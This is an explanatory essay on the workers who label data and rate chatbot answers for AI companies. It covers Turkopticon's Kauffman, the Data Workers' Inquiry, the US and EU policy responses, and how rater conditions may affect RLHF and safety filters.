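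Fasica Gebrekidan, an Ethiopian who had also moderated for Sama, interviewed former colleagues from Tigray. They had fled the war there and then had to review posts about it at work. Her report describes psychological trauma and drug dependency among the moderators.

Some of the inquiries overlap with Kauffman's complaint about undisclosed purposes. James Oyange investigated requests for pictures of workers' feet, much like the one Kauffman had seen on Mechanical Turk. At the launch, Miceli spoke of people in Syria labeling satellite images of areas that war might recently have hit. She thought the images were probably for surveillance or weapons systems, but she was guessing from the content of the task, as Kauffman was about the desert.

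Sources differ on the number of participants. An older page, DAIR's *Data Workers' Inquiry*, gives 16 workers at the top and 15 further down. The Data Workers' Inquiry home page now gives 19, but it lists 24 pieces, several with more than one author. Miceli and colleagues count 25 workers and 21 works between 2023 and 2025. The project most likely grew while parts of its websites stayed the same, so 25 is the best figure for that period.

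### Whether a few workers can speak for many

An outsider would have struggled to collect some of these accounts. Women who already knew Ranta as a colleague told her about sexual violence, and the Telus moderators trusted the team enough to break their NDAs. But 25 people are too few to show how common such experiences are. Because participants had to be involved in organizing, the project also left out workers who were content with their jobs or too frightened to organize.

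Many Turkers do not want others to tell their story. *Voices of Workers* (Du and Lease, 2022) analyzed 26 discussions from a Reddit forum for Turkers with more than 80,000 members. Some discussions began with journalists or researchers asking for interviews, and in others workers discussed news coverage. The first reply to an interview request was often a question about pay. One worker had given the *New York Times* 70 minutes without pay, and another said journalists had misrepresented them twice. Some found comparisons with slavery offensive.

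They also feared losing income, because reports of exploitation might drive requesters away and favorable coverage might attract more workers to compete for the same tasks. Their circumstances varied widely. One, too ill to go out to work, wrote "I turk to survive," while another spent the earnings on bubble tea and Christmas presents.

These discussions are not a representative sample either. Du and Lease point out that the discussions leave out everyone who did not post, and one forum member said high earners were too busy for the site. The paper discloses that Amazon supports Lease as an Amazon Scholar. Still, only five people appeared in more than one discussion, so the complaints did not come from a small group of regulars. Similar concerns may exist in Kenya, where the Data Labelers Association, a workers' group, planned an October 2026 webinar on the subject, according to ISOC Live's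 *Confronting the politics of research and journalism on data work and AI* (2026).

The Inquiry addresses some of these objections. It pays people for their time and lets them decide what to publish, so no journalist can quote them out of context in the original work. It does less to address the fear of publicity, because if a client left, colleagues who never agreed to take part could also lose work.

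Miceli and colleagues do not present their 25 workers as a representative sample. They argue that workers have "epistemic authority", meaning that researchers should treat them as experts who can analyze their own jobs as well as describe them. They also admit that the organizers influenced the results. The organizers helped structure and edit the works, and worried that each change might weaken the worker's own voice. One participant supported free-market policies and criticized socialism, which made the team ask whether it had wrongly assumed that workers would share its politics. INDL's *The Data Workers' Inquiry* (2024), the program for a conference panel that included Kauffman, listed the method's limits as a topic for discussion.

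Their argument is convincing about what happens inside a workplace, where workers see things that managers may hide from visitors. It doesn't extend to how many other workplaces are similar. Workers also can't say what a client did with their labels if no one told them. In the Appen case, journalists with access to military contracts could find out more about the clients than Ismail.

Workers do not agree on what to call themselves. Some moderators in Kenya saw themselves as tech workers, while moderators in Germany insisted they were data workers. A group of platform labelers did not want to be counted with moderators, who they thought had better legal protection. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) describes Data Workers United, a new initiative to connect data workers across countries. These disagreements could be an obstacle for it.

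The Yale researcher Julián Posada reached some of the same conclusions in a more conventional study. His book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, examines three data work platforms in Venezuela. He chose the country after a colleague noticed a surprising amount of web traffic from there to data work sites. The pandemic then forced him to do the research remotely, he told Hendrix (2026) in *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*.

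Posada interviewed 38 data workers and, unlike the Inquiry's team, kept control of the questions and the analysis. He also studied web traffic and the instructions workers received. Most of the workers did not know who they were working for or why, according to Democracy Now!'s *Platform Extractivism* (2026). This evidence from other platforms and another country supports Kauffman's complaint, though 38 interviews are also too few to show how widespread the problem is.

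Posada (2026), in *Data Work and Platform Extractivism*, also describes a couple with mixed feelings about the platforms. They lost their livelihoods in Colombia during the pandemic and returned to Venezuela. Their 13-year-old son opened an account on the platform Hive and earned 18 cents labeling street scenes. Soon the whole family was working, and in December 2020 they made $20 in one day. By the following summer they could not earn the $5 a week they needed to withdraw their money. They told Posada they were grateful for what the platforms had once given them but could no longer live on the work.

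## What she asks of lawmakers and companies, and how it bears on AI safety

On September 13, 2023, four US senators and four members of the House, led by Senator Ed Markey and Representative Pramila Jayapal, wrote to nine AI companies about the people who label their data and rate their chatbots' answers. The companies were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Inflection AI, Scale AI and IBM. Several of the companies' leaders were due in Congress that day for the first of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's "Insight Forums" on AI, according to *Rep. Jayapal, Sen. Markey Lead Colleagues in Demanding Answers from AI Companies* (Office of Rep. Jayapal, 2023).

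In the letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2023), the lawmakers cited Turkopticon's *Managed by code* as evidence that many workers go unpaid without explanation. They also cited the $1.77 median wage for Mechanical Turk, which was already an old estimate.

The lawmakers' eight questions covered much of what Kauffman had complained about. They asked whether a person reviewed each suspension and whether workers received their stored earnings before losing an account. They also asked how companies priced piecework and whether the estimate allowed for training and breaks. In the questions, "your company" included contractors, subcontractors and outside platforms, so a company could not answer for its own staff alone. But the lawmakers did not ask whether workers were told the purpose of a task or warned before seeing disturbing content.

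Kauffman and Hanna (2023), in *Turkopticon and The Distributed AI Research (DAIR) Institute Applaud Congressional Letter*, welcomed the questions in separate statements. Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, called for accountability from large technology firms. Kauffman called the letter "a step forward" and said Amazon had not wanted to work with Turkopticon on mass rejections.

### The companies' answers and the letter to Schumer

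The lawmakers wanted written answers by October 11. Later that month, 24 organizations, including Turkopticon and DAIR, wrote to Schumer that the companies had "failed to adequately answer". Computer Weekly's *US civil society groups demand better conditions for AI workers* gives the fullest account of what the companies did. The magazine asked all nine for comment. Scale AI confirmed that it had replied to Congress, Microsoft said it had nothing to share, and the other seven did not respond. Jayapal's office did not tell the magazine whether she was satisfied. Individual lawmakers cannot compel a company to reply. Any answers do not appear to be public, so outsiders can't check the groups' claim.

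Most of Turkopticon's *AI Worker Letter to Schumer* concerns people whose employers use AI to manage or replace them, such as warehouse staff whom Amazon times between package scans. It gives data workers one paragraph and the first of its eight demands, which is that Congress prioritize their health, safety and wages. Other demands, such as a stronger right to organize, could also help them.

The groups sent the letter as Schumer's second forum began. The forum's guests included 12 industry executives and one labor leader, according to Turkopticon's press release *20+ Groups Tell Congress*. In the release, Kauffman said workers should lead any debate about AI policy, "not billionaires who profit from them".

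Three years later, Kauffman credited Markey and Jayapal with drawing attention to data workers but wrote that the United States still had no comprehensive federal framework to protect them. She thinks Congress focuses on AI's effects on traditional workplaces and neglects the people AI depends on. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a typical example of this focus, in which two senators from opposite parties sought better figures on how AI affects the workforce. The coalition letter that Turkopticon signed had much the same focus.

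### The European Parliament in November 2024

In early 2025 the Weizenbaum Institute said that Kauffman had recently spoken at the European Parliament about organizing in digital labor. She most likely spoke at "(Un)Artificial Intelligence: Workers Behind the Machine", an event on November 21, 2024. *AI Workers Go To Brussels* (Casilli, 2024) announced a delegation of workers and organizers from Colombia, Italy, Spain, Syria and the United States. The sociologist Antonio Casilli organized it with Milagros Miceli and Leïla Chaibi, a French member of the Parliament. *Who Trains the Data for European Artificial Intelligence?* (Miceli, Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2024) reports that data workers also addressed a forum there on February 22, but that is too early for a speech the institute called recent.

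Voxeurop's *Not-so-artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes Kauffman in its report on the November event but doesn't make clear which remarks she made to the meeting and which to the reporter. She said people in Latin America and India "were paid much less than me for exactly the same work". Ideally, she said, data workers would be recognized as experts and have equal pay, equal access to work, and psychological support.

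The other speakers showed what unequal access can mean. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, kept five platforms open on a small laptop and sometimes got up at three in the morning for tasks that paid one to five cents. Yasser Al Rayes, who joined from Damascus, had described in a film for the Data Workers' Inquiry how he had to start again when a client rejected a full day's tasks, all of which his supervisors had approved.

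The EU had adopted its Platform Work Directive the month before, and member states had until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Privacy International. It is too early to judge the effect. The directive covers work done inside the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters, so it could help a data worker in Spain but not Fuentes or Al Rayes. The Parliament has since recommended that a human take part in any decision to dismiss a worker or change their pay, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament demands protections against algorithmic management at work*. That would address some complaints about automatic suspensions, but the recommendation is not binding.

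### Which workers her proposals would reach

Kauffman and Adrienne Williams proposed a broader program in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2023. Much of it would not cover contractors on a global platform.

Their first proposal is for companies to commit to being transparent about how they use AI and to let workers and consumers opt out of data collection. A company could extend this commitment to contractors in any country, but subcontracting makes that difficult. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, Casilli describes an American company whose order passes through Chinese, Japanese and Spanish platforms before reaching workers in France. For those workers to learn how the company uses AI, all three platforms would have to pass the information on.

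They also ask national and international labor organizations to sanction companies when workers file complaints of unfair labor practices. US law on such practices protects employees but not independent contractors, so a Turker would first have to overturn their classification as a contractor. They give an example of pressure working. Appen dismissed six workers in 2023 after they organized with the Alphabet Workers Union, and a few weeks later the union announced that the workers had their jobs back, with back pay. Most Turkers abroad have no comparable union to support them.

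Sectoral bargaining, in which one agreement sets terms for a whole industry, would help where the law allows it and lets contractors take part. But a client could avoid an agreement in one country by sending the same task to another. Kauffman and Williams concede that unionizing hundreds of thousands of workers across some 200 countries is "unfeasible" for now.

The remaining two proposals concern job losses more than data work. Tax incentives for companies that refuse to replace workers with AI would protect people already on a payroll. Universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, would reach American Turkers whatever their employment status and make it easier to refuse badly paid tasks. Workers in other countries would benefit only if their own governments paid for it. The two authors say basic income must not come at the expense of existing social programs.

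Kauffman's newer proposal is narrower and would reach more data workers. In February 2026 she asked platforms to let people opt out of projects that build or maintain weapons or surveillance systems. Platforms already screen workers by details such as whether they own an iPhone, so they could apply the choice to every account. A client would have to label the project honestly but would not have to reveal its details to workers, which allows for her point that some work is classified. The opt-out would not help when a client later resells the data, or when a worker cannot afford to turn the job down.

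### Where data workers enter safety training

In RLHF, developers use people's comparisons of answers to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer. This model then scores the chatbot's new answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If raters consistently give low ratings to instructions for making a weapon, the chatbot learns to refuse such requests. If they miss a subtle danger in an answer, the scoring model may learn to score similar answers highly.

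For filters, workers instead read passages and mark those that contain, for example, threats or sexual abuse. Developers train a classifier on these examples to recognize similar text, which they can remove from training data or block before a user sees it.

Before ChatGPT's release, OpenAI used workers in Kenya to help build a filter that kept harmful text from users. The workers reviewed tens of thousands of passages, including detailed descriptions of murder, rape and child sexual abuse. Citing *Time*, Kauffman and Williams write in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the outsourcing company Sama paid these workers as little as $1.32 an hour after tax.

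The case is several years old, and pay or support at Sama may have changed. In 2024 the Oxford professor Mark Graham praised the company for capping the working week at 45 hours, according to the European Training Foundation's *The hidden workforce powering AI*. The cap limits workers' weekly exposure to such material but does not guarantee better pay or counseling.

### How much AI still depends on this work

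Kauffman told Voxeurop that generative AI "will always need humans" because language keeps changing. *The myth of automation*, Arets's article about an interview with Casilli, presents the same view. But developers have found ways to train models with far fewer human judgments.

One is AI feedback, in which a model compares the answers by applying principles that people have written. In a version Anthropic described in 2022, AI judged harmfulness while people still rated helpfulness. Another, suited to mathematics and programming, uses software to check the final answer or run the code against tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on such checks for its R1 model, released in January 2025, though people also cleaned up some of the early examples. Once someone has written the problem and the test, a model can make thousands of attempts without a rater reading any of them.

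Some of the remaining human work has moved to people with specialized knowledge. In his conversation with Hendrix, Julián Posada discussed a book in which he argues that gig-style terms are spreading even to doctors and lawyers. People also still do unpleasant work for low pay. In *New Report by AFP*, Casilli reposts an investigation that describes people sorting and annotating thousands of crime scene images to train a model to write autopsy reports. Such training work generally pays a few dollars.

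Kauffman's claim therefore holds for current systems if "need humans" includes experts and the people who write tests. The word "always" makes it a forecast, and her reason for it is weak because a model can learn new slang from text that people write for one another, without anyone being paid to label it. Her former Turkopticon colleague Krista Pawloski goes further in an In These Times article, whose subheading suggests that human labor could be used to halt AI. That would require workers who are hard to replace. Fuentes told the Brussels event that jobs had become rarer over the last few years, which suggests that people doing simple tasks have little power to halt AI.

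### Whether poor conditions make safety data worse

The lawmakers who wrote to the nine companies also argued that bad working conditions could make AI less safe. They wrote that workers screen out dangerous chatbot answers but may have little time to assess each one. Their source for the time pressure was a Twitter post by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA). The union and TechEquity later reported time pressure, inadequate training and unclear evaluation criteria among US data workers. This makes the complaint more credible, but they did not measure how time pressure affects the workers' labels.

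Piecework could cause the problem. Suppose a task pays 25 cents to compare two 400-word answers. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs over three minutes to read both, and earns $4.50 an hour. To make $15 an hour, they must finish one comparison a minute, which leaves time to read less than a third of the text.

Hurried raters do little damage if their errors are random and several people judge each answer, because many of the errors cancel out. Shared errors are more serious. If everyone skims, raters may repeatedly prefer confident answers with a dangerous mistake in the last paragraph, and the model will learn to produce more of them. Fear of having work rejected could have a similar effect when requesters treat the majority response as correct, because a rater who notices a danger that others have missed has a reason to keep quiet.

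The strongest example in the lawmakers' letter is research that traced the removal of LGBTQ content from YouTube to data workers in a country that censored such material, rather than to an algorithmic error. This is good evidence that the circumstances of the people who label data affect the product. It is weaker evidence about the effects of poor working conditions, since doubling those workers' pay would not have changed the censorship they lived under.

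Better pay may not improve accuracy by itself. In a 2009 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found that people did more tasks when paid more, but did them no better. The tasks were simple, such as putting images in order, whereas judging a long answer about medicine or weapons takes more care. A direct test would have people rate the same dangerous answers under different pay and time limits, then compare their ratings with those of experts. The lawmakers cited no such test. Until someone runs one, the case for giving raters more time and better instructions is stronger than the case that higher pay alone would make models safer.

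### Present harms and extinction risk

Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender argue that talk of human extinction distracts regulators from harm that AI already causes. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they list wrongful arrests, wage theft by management software and the "often traumatic labor" of labeling data for chatbot guardrails. They also wrote that language models cannot reason. That claim looks wrong now that models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming, but the complaint about labor does not depend on it. The two have not softened their criticism since, and a note for the November 16, 2026 episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, refers to "'AI safety' grifters".

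Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, took the opposite view in an October 2025 talk at the Conference on Language Modeling. He argued that progress on any one of these risks helps with the others, according to *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), a commentary from CNTR, a technology research center at Brown University. The commentary objects that research on extinction risk has much more money and political support than research on present harms, which faces government cuts. It welcomes a $500 million, five-year program by ten philanthropic leaders as a partial remedy.

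Carlini and his critics could both be right. If careful, well-briefed raters produce better safety data, improving their conditions would help with present and future risks, as he suggests, but such work could still go unfunded.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp attribute the conflict to how some people set priorities. They accept that the two kinds of research could inform each other, but they object to multiplying a small chance of extinction by a nearly unlimited number of future people, because the result outweighs any present harm. This is a fair criticism, but not everyone worried about extinction relies on that calculation. Someone who thinks AI could kill people alive today has reason enough to treat the risk as urgent.

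Kauffman does not appear to have taken a public position on extinction risk. DAIR describes her subject as the human labor behind AI and the ethical questions around it. The views of Hanna, her colleague there, are not evidence of her own. The largest future danger in her article with Williams is mass unemployment. When she explained in 2026 why Congress overlooks data workers, she blamed its focus on other people's jobs and did not mention extinction.
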